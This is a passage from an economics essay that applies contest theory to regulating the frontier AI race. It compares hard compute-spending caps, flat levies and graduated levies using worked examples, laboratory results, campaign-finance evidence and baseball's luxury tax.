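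They also argue that the best cap is zero, which amounts to a ban. They measure welfare as the sum of the rivals' profits, and a ban saves all the money the rivals would have spent competing with each other. The result holds in their private-information model for several standard distributions, including the uniform one used here. It applies poorly to compute, because spending on compute also produces better models, which may benefit or harm people outside the contest.

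Their result on average spending also depends on the regulator having no information about which rival is stronger. *Caps in asymmetric all-pay auctions with incomplete information* drops that assumption. Each of the two rivals still knows only its own prize, but everyone knows which one is likely to have the larger prize, and a cap can again raise total spending. Regulators of frontier AI would often be in this position, because they can see which developers have more customers and capital. The result from Matějka and colleagues is therefore less reassuring about a cap on a few well-known companies than about a law that will apply to rivals nobody can yet name.

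### When additional compute costs more

The results so far assume that a developer that spends twice as much gets twice as much compute. *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps* (Gavious, Moldovanu and Sela, 2002) also covers contests in which costs aren't proportional to bids, and each rival knows only its own type. If costs rise in proportion to the bid, or more slowly, a cap can't increase the average bid, however many rivals there are. If costs are convex, meaning that each additional unit costs more than the last, a cap can increase the average bid when there are enough rivals, or with any number of rivals if costs are convex enough.

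A bid in this model is an amount of compute, and its cost is what the developer pays. A spending cap can reduce what developers pay while increasing the compute they buy. Suppose that chips are scarce in the last example, where each developer knows only its own prize. Each developer can buy $25bn of compute at the ordinary price, but anything beyond that costs four times as much. Without a cap, the two developers together expect to pay $33.3bn for compute that would cost $28.2bn at ordinary prices. A spending cap of $25bn each reduces their expected payments to $29.2bn, but all of that money buys compute at the ordinary price, so they get $1bn more compute than before (own calculation).

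Without the cap, developers with large prizes pay heavily for small amounts of extra compute to stay ahead. The cap stops these purchases, which reduces those developers' payments a lot and their compute only a little. Developers with prizes somewhat above $50bn raise their spending to the cap and buy their extra compute at the low price. Olszewski and Siegel explain such increases the same way in contests with very many rivals, and their published version, *Bid caps in large contests*, adds that hard caps always reduce what such rivals pay in total.

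This example assumes a steep price schedule. If compute beyond $25bn cost only twice the ordinary price, the cap would reduce compute as well as payments (own calculation). The example also ignores how one developer's orders affect the price the other pays. If a cap eased a general chip shortage, compute could become cheaper for everybody, and the same spending would buy more of it.

### A laboratory test

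Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2016), in *Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants*, tested caps in an all-pay contest with 240 participants at the University of Bonn, mostly undergraduates. Each round paired a stronger contestant, for whom winning was worth 180 points, with a weaker one, for whom it was worth 60. Participants played 40 rounds against changing opponents and swapped roles halfway through. The experimenters paid them for four of the rounds, at one euro per 60 points.

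Each participant played under one of five sets of rules. The first set had a cap of 200, too high to affect bids. The second had a cap of 29, just under half the weaker contestant's prize, where Che and Gale's theory predicts a large increase in total bids. The other three had a cap of 53 and differed in how they settled ties. Models usually give each contestant an even chance of winning a tie. Szech (2015) showed that a looser cap, combined with ties that favour the weaker contestant, should raise bids even further. In the running example, total spending would be highest, at $75bn, with a cap of $37.5bn and B winning 62.5 percent of ties (own calculation from Szech's formula).

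| Cap | Stronger contestant's chance in a tie | Predicted total | Average bid, stronger | Average bid, weaker | Observed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1/2 | 40 | 35.2 | 11.7 | 46.9 |
| 29 | 1/2 | 58 | 25.3 | 20.2 | 45.5 |
| 53 | 1/2 | 40 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 59.1 |
| 53 | 1/6 | 80 | 29.3 | 27.9 | 57.2 |
| 53 | 0 | 68 | 27.0 | 32.3 | 59.3 |

(Figures in points, from Llorente-Saguer and colleagues. The totals for the cap of 53 are sums of the average bids.)

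The cap of 29 encouraged the weaker contestants, whose average bid rose by more than 70 percent, but the total didn't rise because the stronger contestants' cuts roughly offset the increase. The looser cap of 53 with even ties should in theory have left the total at 40. Instead, the total was 59.1, about a quarter more than the participants bid without an effective cap. Neither cap reduced total bids by a statistically significant amount.

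The cap of 29 gave the weaker contestants little reason to take part. A tie was worth 30 points on average and cost 29, so they could expect to gain only one point by bidding the cap, worth less than two cents, with an even chance of losing 29 points. Participants who said they were unwilling to take risks tended to avoid that bid. Mistakes could also lower total spending but not raise it, because nobody could bid more than 29. The stronger contestants still bid the cap 83 percent of the time.

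B would face the same choice at a cap of $29bn, since its prize is $60bn. It would gain $31bn or lose $29bn with equal probability, for an average gain of $1bn, and a cautious board might well decline. At a cap of $25bn the average gain would be a more tempting $5bn, but total spending would be only $2bn higher than without a cap. In theory, therefore, a cap raises total spending most when B has the least reason to spend up to it.

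The increase at the cap of 53 is less secure than it appears in the table. In the second half of the rounds in each role, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues found a significant increase over the uncapped contest only when the weaker contestant won every tie. They attribute most of the departures from theory to limited reasoning. Some participants seem to have chosen the best reply to an opponent who bids at random, and others the best reply to those participants. This accounts for the many bids at zero and at 53 that the theory doesn't predict.

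Large companies with finance departments may reason further than students playing for a few euros, although they have fewer rounds to learn from. The experiment also has no noisy version, so it can't test Fang's result. It does support the more limited claim that, without noise, a cap can encourage the weaker rival enough to cancel the intended reduction in spending.

### Ties and head starts

A low cap makes both developers spend the same amount on compute, so something else has to decide the race, and it may not give them equal chances. If A has the better researchers, it will probably win more than half of these ties. In the running example, no cap raises total spending if A wins at least 60 percent of ties, because B then won't always spend the full amount unless the cap is below $24bn (own calculation). Szech found that the paradox disappears altogether when the stronger contestant wins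 every tie.

A developer may also start ahead, with chips, data and customers that let it win even when it spends somewhat less than a rival. Pastine and Pastine (2012), in *Incumbency advantage and political campaign spending limits*, analysed this case for elections in which voters initially lean towards the incumbent. The challenger has to outspend the incumbent to overcome this lead, and a cap limits how far it can do so. The incumbent never needs to spend as much as the cap. Pastine and Pastine find that a cap always improves the incumbent's chances if a dollar is equally effective for both candidates.

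Suppose A starts the all-pay contest with an advantage worth $12bn of compute. Without a cap, the developers together spend $36.5bn on average and B wins with probability 0.29. Under a cap of $29bn, A can guarantee a win by spending just over $17bn, and B stays out 83 percent of the time. Total spending drops to $14.7bn on average and B's probability of winning drops to 0.06. If the cap were below $12bn, B couldn't catch up and neither developer would spend anything (own calculation). When the developers started level, the $29bn cap instead raised total spending and evened the odds.

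Pastine and Pastine also allow the challenger's money to be more effective than the incumbent's. A moderate cap can then help the challenger, while a stricter one helps the incumbent again. They find that stricter limits may increase expected spending, so head starts don't rule out the paradox either.

### Evidence from campaign limits

The nearest field evidence comes from elections, because many governments cap candidates' spending. In the United States, real spending on congressional campaigns doubled between 1976 and 1992, after Congress limited contributions. Che and Gale note that this fits their prediction but doesn't establish it. Much else changed in those years, and donors could avoid the limits by giving to political parties. The law also capped each donor's contributions rather than each candidate's spending.

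A reform in Brazil allows a better comparison. It limited spending in mayoral elections, and a discontinuity in the rule that set the limits meant that otherwise similar places faced stricter or looser ones. Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2022), in *Money and Politics*, used this discontinuity to separate the effect of the limits from other differences between places. Under stricter limits, sitting mayors were re-elected less often. Stricter limits also attracted more candidates, who were on average less wealthy and relied less on their own money. In a 2017 draft, Avis and colleagues interpreted these findings with a contest model.

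The fall in re-election is evidence that a cap can help weaker rivals in a real contest, as it helps B in the running example. It also suggests that sitting mayors in Brazil owed part of their advantage to money, because if they had differed from their challengers only in initial popularity, a cap should have protected them. But the paradox is about total spending, and we can't tell from the number of candidates or the election results whether that rose or fell.

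Two further differences limit how far the Brazilian results apply to compute. Chips and trained models carry over to the next stage of the AI race in a way that votes don't carry over to the next election, so a leading developer's head start may be harder for a cap to overcome. The Brazilian comparison was also possible only because the country has thousands of municipalities. The frontier race has only a few developers, and a cap would probably apply to all of them at once, leaving no similar uncapped group for comparison.

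## What a flat levy does to total spending

A flat levy reduces total compute spending by the same proportion however noisy the race is, as long as every developer pays the same rate and each developer's chance of winning depends only on the ratio of their spending. A 50 percent levy cuts compute spending by a third. The developers' total outlay, including the levy, stays the same, and so do their chances of winning.

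### Why outlay doesn't change

Write t for the levy rate, so that t = 0.5 means 50 percent. If A spends a on compute and B spends b, their outlays are x = (1 + t)a and y = (1 + t)b. The levy multiplies both sums by the same number, so x/y = a/b, and A's chance of winning is the same whether we calculate it from compute spending or from outlay. A's expected profit is therefore

100 × xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ) − x.

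The levy rate has dropped out, so A chooses its outlay x exactly as it chose its compute spending when there was no levy, and B does the same. In equilibrium, each developer's outlay therefore equals what it used to spend on compute, and its compute spending is that amount divided by 1 + t (own derivation). The argument also covers randomised spending, any number of developers, and the all-pay contest, where the developer with the higher outlay always has more compute.

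In the lottery contest, a 50 percent levy cuts A's compute spending from $23.4bn to $15.6bn and B's from $14.1bn to $9.4bn.

| Contest | Total compute spending, no levy | Total compute spending, 50% levy | Levy revenue | A's chance of winning, with or without levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | $19.7bn | $13.1bn | $6.6bn | 0.56 |
| r = 1 (lottery) | $37.5bn | $25.0bn | $12.5bn | 0.63 |
| r = 1.7 | $48.8bn | $32.5bn | $16.3bn | 0.70 |
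| All-pay | $48.0bn | $32.0bn | $16.0bn | 0.70 |

(Own calculations. Spending and revenue are expected values.)

A levy of 100 percent halves compute spending, whatever the prizes and the noise. To bring spending down to a particular sum, such as $20bn, a regulator still has to know what the developers would spend without a levy.

The developers' profits don't change either, because each pays out as much as before and wins as often. The cost falls on the companies that sell them chips, buildings and electricity, which lose $12.5bn of sales in the lottery contest while the treasury gains the same amount. Revenue keeps rising with the rate, to $18.8bn at 100 percent and $30bn at 400 percent, so in this model a regulator never has to choose between less compute and more revenue.

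### Where the result fails

In the logit form, chances depend on the difference in spending. A levy works like extra noise because it makes each dollar of difference more expensive. With k = 0.05, where only A spends, a 10 percent levy cuts A's spending from $19.2bn to $14.5bn, a reduction of 25 percent instead of 9. With a levy of 25 percent or more, A stops spending and the treasury collects nothing (own calculation).

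A levy reduces compute spending less when costs are convex. Suppose each developer in the lottery contest can buy $10bn of compute at the ordinary price but pays double for anything beyond that. Without a levy, B buys $10bn of compute and A buys an amount that would cost $12.4bn at the ordinary price, and together they pay $24.7bn. A 50 percent levy on these payments reduces A's purchase to $10bn and leaves B's unchanged. Compute spending falls by only 19 percent and the amount of compute by 11 percent, while total outlay, including the levy, rises to $30bn (own calculation).

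The derivation above still holds if A's investors give it a binding budget for compute and levy together, because that budget limits its outlay. It fails if the limit applies to the compute itself, for instance because A's supplier can deliver only $15bn of chips. In the lottery contest without a levy, each developer would then spend $15bn. With a 50 percent levy, A still buys every chip it can get and B cuts back to $9.5bn, so total compute spending falls by 18 percent and outlay rises from $30bn to $36.7bn (own calculation). Lenders could instead reduce outlay, because they can repossess a data centre but not a levy payment and so might lend less.

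In the model, compute is also worthless once the race is over, but developers can use the same chips to serve customers. If they recover half of what they pay, a dollar of compute has a net cost of 50 cents. A 50 percent levy on the full price doubles that net cost to a dollar, which halves compute spending (own calculation). The levy therefore cuts spending more when chips keep some value after the race, and this may be the most important of these complications for frontier AI.

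### Caps that developers can exceed at a price

Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment*, argue that many caps in real life work more like levies, because people can break them or get round them at extra cost. After the 1999 Israeli elections, the winning candidate's party paid a $3.2m fine for raising $1.2m in breach of campaign finance law. American college sport restricts what universities may offer recruits, and the University of Oregon got round this by spending $3m on its football locker room. Players recalled that clubs evaded an earlier salary cap in British football by handing over money in brown paper envelopes.

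The model is an all-pay contest in which rivals can spend above the cap at an extra cost, which may be a fine, the risk of getting caught or the waste of a workaround. If both rivals face the same costs, and costs rise without a sudden jump, the rival with the higher outlay always has the higher bid, so they are in effect competing in outlay, as under a flat levy. A still expects to pay out $30bn and B $18bn, and A still wins with probability 0.7, but the same outlay buys less.

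A hard cap of $29bn raises total spending in the all-pay contest from $48bn to $58bn. If the regulator instead lets developers exceed $29bn but charges them $9 for every extra dollar of compute, total compute spending falls to $36.5bn and the treasury collects $11.5bn (own calculation). The charge is almost prohibitive, but A can still afford to buy up to $32.1bn of compute, and without noise even a tiny lead over B wins the race. B therefore still stays out four times in ten.

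This contrast disappears when the contest is noisy. In the lottery contest with a limit of $20bn, A's next dollar of compute is worth only $1.22 to it, so a charge of $9 would stop A at the limit, just as a hard cap would (own calculation).

Kaplan and Wettstein note that whether the public gains or loses depends on where the extra cost goes. A government can spend the money from a fine on something useful. If developers avoid a compute cap by renting machines through awkward arrangements abroad, they may spend just as much, but the extra cost is wasted.

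### Luxury taxes in sport

Kaplan and Wettstein also point to the luxury taxes in American baseball and basketball, which charge clubs in proportion to how far their payroll exceeds a threshold. Baseball's owners and players agreed to their tax in 2003 to slow spending, according to Fortune (2026), but clubs feel it has had little or no effect on the Los Angeles Dodgers and the New York Mets in recent years.

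The threshold in 2026 was $244m, and nine clubs exceeded it, according to CBS Sports' *MLB's biggest issues to be solved in the new CBA*. Under the rates listed in FanSided's *MLB's collective bargaining agreement explained, from rookie pay to free agency*, a club that exceeds the threshold for a third year in a row pays 50 percent on the excess, plus surcharges that reach 60 percent once the excess passes $60m. Each further dollar of salary then costs the club $2.10. The Dodgers' payroll for tax purposes was $420.1m, according to Front Office Sports (2026), so at these rates they would owe about $169m in tax (own calculation).

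A bill that size doesn't prove that the tax has failed. If Kaplan and Wettstein's model fitted baseball, the Dodgers would spend the same $589m without the tax, all of it on players. Nobody can observe what the Dodgers' payroll would be without the tax. League figures cited by Fortune show revenue up 247 percent since 2003 and payroll up 149 percent. A tax that restrained salaries would produce such a gap, but so would tougher bargaining by the clubs.

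The model also predicts that the tax won't change who wins, and baseball's owners have a similar complaint. They locked the players out on 2 December 2026 to press for a hard cap, which the league says small-market clubs need to compete for titles more often (CBS News, *MLB to institute lockout Wednesday as owners push salary cap*). Scott Boras, a leading player agent, calls that a smokescreen for fixing costs (CityNews, *MLB says it is locking out players, advancing labor fight*, 2026). Under contest theory, both could be right, since a low enough hard cap evens the odds and also leaves more money with the owners.

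Baseball isn't an all-pay contest, however. CBS Sports notes that the Brewers won the 2026 World Series with a payroll below the $180.2m minimum the league wants to introduce alongside its cap. Clubs also compete for a roughly fixed pool of players, so a tax on every club would mainly lower salaries without changing who plays. Chips are similar in the short run. If factories have already committed to a year's output, a levy may reduce the price of compute much more than the amount developers buy.

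### When a charge narrows the gap between rivals

In their 2006 reply to Kaplan and Wettstein, Che and Gale accept the result for fines and extend it to rivals with different costs. If B pays more than A to raise money, a fine still leaves total outlay unchanged, because B also pays more to raise the money for the fine, so A's proportional advantage stays the same. But Che and Gale show that total outlay rises if the penalty reduces that advantage.

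Suppose a dollar of compute costs A $1 but costs B $1.50 because B's financing is expensive. In the all-pay contest, the two together buy $28bn of compute on average, at a total cost of $32bn, and B wins with probability 0.2. A 50 percent levy raises A's cost to $1.50 and B's to $2.25. The total cost stays at $32bn and compute falls by a third, to $18.7bn. If, instead of the levy, inspections and delays cost each developer 50 cents per dollar of compute, A's cost is again $1.50, but B's is only $2.00. B's chance of winning rises to 0.225 and the total cost to $36bn, while compute falls only to $21.8bn (own calculation from Che and Gale's formulas). Che and Gale give prison as an example of this kind of penalty, since it is no worse for a lobbyist who has trouble raising funds.

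They find a similar effect when rivals can replace money with effort. A limit on money then constrains the better fund-raiser more, which narrows the gap between the rivals and raises total costs. A levy on compute might do the same if A relied on very large clusters of chips and B on clever engineering, because the levy would leave B's main strength untaxed.

Charging the developers different rates has a stronger effect. If only A paid the 50 percent levy, the lead would be worth $66.7bn of compute to A ($100bn/1.5). A and B would then be almost evenly matched, and total compute spending in the all-pay contest would rise from $48bn to $57bn. In the lottery contest, spending would still fall, but only to $31.6bn, compared with $25bn under a flat levy (own calculation). A levy meant to slow the race could therefore speed it up if it exempted the follower. Senator Wyden's draft tax sets a higher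 rate for data centres that hyperscalers use, so it could tax a developer that uses them more heavily than one that rents from a smaller operator.

### When somebody favours one side

Politicians usually have policy preferences, and a lobbyist whose position they like less has to outspend the rival by some margin to win. *Caps on Political Contributions, Monetary Penalties and Politician Preferences* (Pastine and Pastine, 2009) adds this margin to the all-pay model with fines. Fines are the usual penalty in the United States, where the Federal Election Commission imposed them in 600 cases between 2003 and 2008, for a total of $18.6m. When the politician favours one lobbyist, a cap enforced by fines always changes total outlay. It falls more heavily on the unfavoured lobbyist, who has to spend more to win. Total contributions can even rise if the politician mildly favours the lobbyist with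 the smaller prize and the cap isn't too strict. *Soft Money and Campaign Finance Reform* (Pastine and Pastine, 2013) reaches the same conclusions when lobbyists can evade the cap by giving to outside groups, whose spending the politician values less because he doesn't control it.

No one awards the lead in AI, so the closest equivalent to a politician favoring one bidder for a contract may be a head start in customers or chips, or a government that trusts one developer with sensitive work. These advantages don't depend on new spending, so the levy doesn't affect them.

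Suppose the advantage is again worth $12bn of compute. At a levy of 50 percent, the other developer has to pay $18bn to make up for it.

| $12bn advantage | Total compute spending, no levy | Total compute spending, 50% levy | Change | Total outlay with levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For A | $36.5bn | $20.7bn | −43% | $31.1bn |
| None | $48.0bn | $32.0bn | −33% | $48.0bn |
| For B | $60.0bn | $44.0bn | −27% | $66.0bn |

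(Own calculations for the all-pay contest. Figures are expected values.)

The levy cuts total spending most when A, which has the larger prize, also has the advantage. This is probably the more common case, because a developer with many customers tends to have both. In this case, the levy also slightly reduces B's chance of winning, from 0.29 to 0.27. When B has the advantage, that advantage partly offsets A's larger prize, and the levy brings the two closer together, so they compete harder.

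An allowance can hurt an unfavoured challenger. Pastine and Pastine find that a strict cap constrains both sides, while a looser one may constrain only the unfavoured side. If A has the advantage and the 50 percent charge applies only to spending above $42bn, only B would pay it, and B's chance of winning would drop to 0.24 (own calculation from their formulas).

These results apply to advantages of a fixed size. If A's researchers instead get more out of every dollar of compute, the chances of winning still depend on the ratio of spending, and a flat levy again cuts compute by a third without changing those chances.

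### Contests with many participants

Uneven costs no longer cause problems when there are many contestants. *Bid caps in large contests* (2019) compares hard caps with flexible ones, such as levies, in all-pay contests with many unequal contestants and prizes.

| | Hard cap | Flexible cap |
|---|---|---|
| Total outlay | Always falls | Hardly changes |
| Total bids, linear or concave costs | Fall | Fall |
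| Total bids, convex costs | Can rise | Fall |

An example in the working version by Olszewski and Siegel shows that a charge on high bids can lower the average bid while a hard cap raises it. Half of a very large group of contestants win identical prizes, and the contestants' valuations range evenly from 0 to 1. A bid costs its face value up to 0.25, and anything beyond that costs four times as much. Without a cap, the half with the higher valuations bid 0.3125 each and the rest bid nothing, so the average is 0.156. A charge on bids above 0.25 lowers the average because the top half bid less and the others still bid nothing. A hard cap at 0.25 stops the top half from bidding high enough to keep the others out. Two thirds of the contestants then bid 0.25, and the average rises to 0.167.

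Olszewski and Siegel find that a flexible cap lowers total bids in a large contest even if it raises some contestants' costs more than others'. All contestants face almost the same rivals, so raising one contestant's costs hardly changes the competition for the rest. This reasoning doesn't apply to a race between A and B, where each is the other's only rival. The frontier has a few developers and, in this model, a single prize, so the warnings from Che and Gale and from Pastine and Pastine are more relevant to it.

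The number of rivals may matter less than how similar they are. Olszewski and Siegel suggest that, at least when costs are linear, hard caps do not raise spending whenever the contestants face similar competition, as they can even in a small contest between equals. If A and B both valued the lead at $100bn, they would together spend $100bn in the all-pay contest, and no hard cap could raise that total (own calculation). A frontier with three or four evenly matched developers might therefore behave more like a large contest than a frontier with a clear leader and a single challenger would.

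## Why graduated levies outperform hard caps in noisy contests

A hard cap can make the race closer, but it raises no money. A flat levy raises money but usually leaves each developer's chance of winning unchanged. A graduated levy can raise money and make the race closer, because it can start at a level of spending that only the stronger developer exceeds. Fu and colleagues compare hard caps with levies in noisy contests and conclude that some levy always does better than a hard cap.

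"Better" depends on what the designer, whoever sets the rules, wants. In their model the designer tries to maximise

total compute spending + λ × levy revenue.

The weight λ (lambda) is how much the designer values a dollar of revenue relative to a dollar of compute spending. At λ = 0.5, for example, $30bn of spending and $4bn of revenue give a score of $32bn. This designer wants more spending, as the organiser of a research competition might, but an AI regulator may want less.

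Fu and colleagues also find that the best levy has a piecewise constant marginal rate, which means that each band of spending has its own fixed rate, as in most income taxes, and that a designer who cares only about total spending (λ = 0) should not intervene at all.

A flat levy never helps this designer. Revenue is outlay minus compute spending, so the score equals (1 − λ) × compute spending + λ × outlay. A flat levy reduces compute spending and leaves outlay unchanged, so the score falls if λ is below 1 and stays the same if λ is 1 (own derivation). A levy can raise the score only by changing the competition between the developers.

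### Replacing a cap with a levy

Under a hard cap of $20bn in the lottery contest, A's next dollar of compute is worth $1.22 to it. A 22 percent levy on spending above $14.6bn, the amount B spends under that cap, would therefore also stop A at $20bn. B would pay no levy and spend the same as under the cap. Total compute spending is $34.6bn either way, but the levy also raises $1.2bn from the $5.4bn that A spends above the threshold, so any designer who values revenue prefers it.

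| Instrument | A's spending | B's spending | Total | Levy revenue | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $23.4bn | $14.1bn | $37.5bn | 0 | 0.63 |
| Hard cap of $20bn | $20.0bn | $14.6bn | $34.6bn | 0 | 0.58 |
| 22% levy above $14.6bn | $20.0bn | $14.6bn | $34.6bn | $1.2bn | 0.58 |
| 8.3% flat levy | $21.7bn | $13.0bn | $34.6bn | $2.9bn | 0.63 |

(Own calculations for the lottery contest.)

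Graduated levies beat hard caps, but not every other policy. The flat levy in the last row raises more money than the graduated one for the same amount of compute. With prizes of $100bn and $60bn, this designer does best by imposing neither a cap nor a levy.

This way of replacing a cap works only if A spends more than B. A cap of $15bn makes both spend $15bn, so a levy starting at $15bn that kept A there would collect nothing. The designer can do better with a 60 percent levy on spending above $15bn, which leads A to spend $15.6bn while B stays at almost exactly $15bn. Total spending rises from $30bn to $30.6bn, and the levy brings in $0.4bn (own calculation). The formulas in the online appendix by Fu and colleagues imply that, for any two unequal developers with r up to 1 and λ no more than 1, a designer who has made the race exactly even always gains by letting the stronger developer pull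 slightly ahead.

### Where the bands begin

The appendix formulas for two developers correspond to a levy with just two bands, where spending up to B's level is exempt and a constant rate applies above it. The reasons are easiest to see for levies whose marginal rate never falls as spending rises (own derivation).

If the free allowance ended below B's level, B would pay the levy too. If the designer then adds a rate to the first band and raises the rate on the second in step, both developers buy less compute, but their total outlay and chances of winning stay the same. The extra charge acts like a flat levy, which never raises the score. If the allowance ended above B's level, the designer would give up revenue from A for no benefit.

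The rate above the allowance is constant because only the rate on A's last dollar determines how much A spends. In the $20bn example, the designer could charge 10 percent between $14.6bn and $17bn and 22 percent after that. A would still buy $20bn of compute but would pay $0.3bn less in levy. Charging the full rate on all spending above the allowance collects the most money without changing how much A buys.

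With several developers of different strengths, the same reasoning suggests a new band at each developer's level of spending. The designer would need to know a lot about the developers to set these bands. Even with only two developers, the designer has to predict what B will spend under the levy, which depends on both prizes and on r.

### The cost effect and the competition effect

Fu and colleagues explain the designer's choice as a trade-off between two effects. Through the cost effect, a levy discourages spending by making compute more expensive. Through the competition effect, a levy on the stronger developer narrows the gap between the two developers, which gives both more reason to spend.

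The spending rule for Tullock contests separates a levy's cost effect from its competition effect. Each developer's compute spending is r × its prize × A's chance of winning × B's chance of winning, divided by 1 plus its marginal levy rate. Suppose the designer charges 1 percent on whatever A spends above B's level. The charge directly reduces A's spending by about 1 percent, which is the cost effect. It also brings the two chances of winning closer together, which increases their product. This raises both developers' spending by about r × (A's chance − B's chance) percent, which is the competition effect.

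| Effect of a 1% levy on A's spending above B's | B's prize is $60bn | B's prize is $40bn |
|---|---|---|
| Cost effect | −$234m | −$204m |
| Competition effect | +$94m | +$122m |
| Change in total compute spending | −$141m | −$82m |
| Levy revenue | +$94m | +$122m |
| Change in spending plus revenue | −$47m | +$41m |

(Own calculations for the lottery contest. Figures may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

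The levy is more attractive when B is weaker. The race is then more lopsided, so there is more to gain from making it closer, and A exceeds B's level by more, so there is more to tax.

Total compute spending falls in both columns. In the lottery contest, the net loss is always 1 percent of B's spending, whatever the prizes. More noise weakens the competition effect further, because r is lower and the two chances of winning are already closer together. For r up to 1, the cost effect on compute spending is therefore always larger than the competition effect, and the levy can help the designer only through the revenue it raises (own derivation). This is why Fu and colleagues recommend no intervention when only total spending counts.

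### When the designer should tax

The appendix gives two conditions for a contest between two developers with r no higher than 1. Write v for B's prize divided by A's. A graduated levy is best if

r × (1 − vʳ)/(1 + vʳ) > (1 − λ(1 − v))/(1 + v).

The fraction on the left is the gap between the developers' chances of winning when there is no levy. If λ = 1, the right-hand side becomes v/(1 + v), B's share of total compute spending. A designer who values revenue as much as spending should therefore tax if r times the gap is greater than B's share.

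In the lottery contest, r = 1 and the condition is (1 − v)/(1 + v) > v/(1 + v), or v < 1/2. The levy is best when B's prize is less than half of A's. The second condition says that no intervention is best if

v × ((2 + r)vʳ − r) > λ × (1 − vʳ) × (r − v).

With r = λ = 1, this becomes 2v² + v − 1 > 0, which holds when v is above 1/2. The two conditions meet at 1/2. With prizes of $100bn and $60bn, v is 0.6 and the designer does nothing. If B valued the lead at $40bn, v would be 0.4 and the designer would tax A.

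The best levy in that case exempts the first $8.7bn and charges 18 percent on the rest. Compute spending falls from $28.6bn to $27.1bn and the levy raises $1.8bn, so the total of spending and revenue improves by less than $0.4bn. The gain is much larger when B is very weak.

| B's prize | Spending without a levy | Best exemption | Best rate | Spending with the levy | Levy revenue | Spending plus revenue |
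|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60bn | $37.5bn | No levy | No levy | $37.5bn | 0 | $37.5bn |
| $40bn | $28.6bn | $8.7bn | 18% | $27.1bn | $1.8bn | $28.9bn |
| $20bn | $16.7bn | $4.1bn | 106% | $14.2bn | $6.3bn | $20.4bn |
| $10bn | $9.1bn | $2.0bn | 275% | $7.3bn | $9.1bn | $16.4bn |

(Own calculations from the appendix formulas, with A's prize at $100bn and r = λ = 1.)

Against B, whose prize is worth $10bn, A needs to spend only $8.3bn to win ten times out of eleven, and it expects a profit of $82.6bn. The levy takes some of that profit and makes the contest more even, raising B's chance of winning from 0.09 to 0.27, but it doesn't produce more compute. For this designer, most of the benefit is the money the levy raises.

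The result therefore depends heavily on λ. In the lottery contest, the designer should tax when v is below λ/(1 + λ). For a levy to be worthwhile, B's prize has to be below $33bn if a dollar of revenue is worth 50 cents of spending, and below $20bn if it is worth 25 cents. More noise (a lower r) also weakens the case for a levy. With λ = 1, this threshold falls from $50bn at r = 1 to $37bn at r = 0.75 and $22bn at r = 0.5 (own calculations).

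When B is very weak, with v close to zero, the condition for a levy reduces to λ + r > 1. At r = 0.5, a designer who values a dollar of revenue at less than 50 cents has no reason to tax even a developer with almost no competition, because spending affects the result so little that a closer race would hardly change what the developers do.

### More than two developers

A single ratio can't describe the differences between three or more developers, so Fu and colleagues study a simpler case in which every developer is either strong or weak. Within each group, all developers have the same prize.

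With one strong developer and at least two weak ones, the result is similar to that for two developers. If λ + r is above 1, a levy is best when the weak developers' prize is a small enough fraction of the strong developer's, and no intervention is best when that fraction is large enough.

Adding weak rivals can extend the range in which a levy helps. Suppose a second challenger joins the lottery contest and also values the lead at $60bn. With λ = 1, the designer should now tax A, because the dividing line has moved from $50bn to $67bn. The levy discourages A but encourages both challengers. The best rate is about 7 percent on spending above $11.1bn, and the improvement is only about $0.1bn (own calculation).

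The result changes when there are two or more strong developers. Fu and colleagues find that, when λ and r are both below 1, it is best not to intervene if the weak developers are either very close to the strong ones or very far behind. A levy can be best only when the gap is between these extremes. With one strong developer, by contrast, the case for a levy is strongest when the rival is very weak.

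A still has to compete with the other strong developers, so it can't relax just because B is weak. Making B competitive again would also require a levy that discourages every strong developer, and B would still probably lose. Fu and colleagues describe this as a hidden selection problem, in which the designer may "abandon" the weaker rival and rely on competition among the stronger ones.

Suppose another developer, C, also values the lead at $100bn. In the lottery contest, A and C spend $25bn each. If B values the lead at $40bn, its first dollar of spending is worth only 80 cents (40/50), so B spends nothing. To get B to spend, the designer has to push A and C's total spending below $40bn, which requires a levy of more than 25 percent on both. If B values the lead at only $10bn, their total has to fall below $10bn, which requires a levy of more than 400 percent. At these threshold rates,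 the levy raises as much money as A and C cut from their compute spending. The designer therefore loses if it values a dollar of revenue less than a dollar of compute spending, unless B's return brings a large enough benefit.

With C in the contest and λ = 0.9, the designer taxes A only when B's prize is between about $44bn and $64bn. Without C, the designer would tax A whenever B's prize was below about $47bn. At λ = 0.5, adding C removes the case for a levy in the lottery contest (own calculations). For frontier AI, the number of developers close to the lead therefore matters as much as how far behind the others are.

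### When spending matters more

Fu and colleagues' two-developer conditions apply to r up to 1, and their paper covers values between 1 and 2 in an extension. The running example shows why that range needs separate treatment.

The competition effect grows with r, so a levy becomes useful to a designer with λ = 1 even when B is fairly strong. With prizes of $100bn and $60bn, this happens at about r = 1.23. At r = 1.4, the best levy exempts the first $19.1bn and charges 7.6 percent above that. Compute spending falls from $49.4bn to $48.8bn and the levy raises $0.8bn, a small improvement (own calculation).

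Above r = 1.47, B stays out of the race some of the time, and a levy can then increase compute spending. At r = 1.7, a levy of slightly more than 35 percent on spending above $24.7bn makes it worthwhile for B to compete every time. Total compute spending rises from $48.8bn to about $55.2bn, and the levy brings in a further $2bn. A hard cap just below $30.5bn increases spending by almost as much but raises no revenue, so the levy still beats the cap (own calculation). But leaving the developers alone is no longer best for a designer who cares only about total spending.

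As noise falls further, a levy needs an ever higher rate to imitate a cap. If the designer wants both developers to spend exactly $29bn, the rate must be high enough to stop A from spending more. When both spend that much, another dollar of spending is worth 25r/29 dollars to A, so the rate must be at least 72 percent at r = 2, 331 percent at r = 5 and 762 percent at r = 10 (own calculation).

In the all-pay contest, no finite levy rate can reproduce the effect of the cap, because spending a dollar more than B wins the whole prize. By Kaplan and Wettstein's result, compute spending plus levy revenue stays at $48bn under a levy that starts gradually, while a hard cap of $29bn produces $58bn of compute spending. A designer with λ between 0 and 1 would choose the cap. Fu and colleagues' ranking of the two instruments therefore holds only when the contest is noisy, although in this example fairly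 little noise is enough for a levy to reproduce the cap's effect.

### An organiser who also picks the winner

*Optimal contest design* (Letina, Liu and Netzer, 2023) finds that an all-pay contest with a cap can be the best contest, even when the organiser observes effort with some error. The paper studies a different designer from Fu and colleagues, and its conclusion seems to contradict theirs because the two rest on different assumptions.

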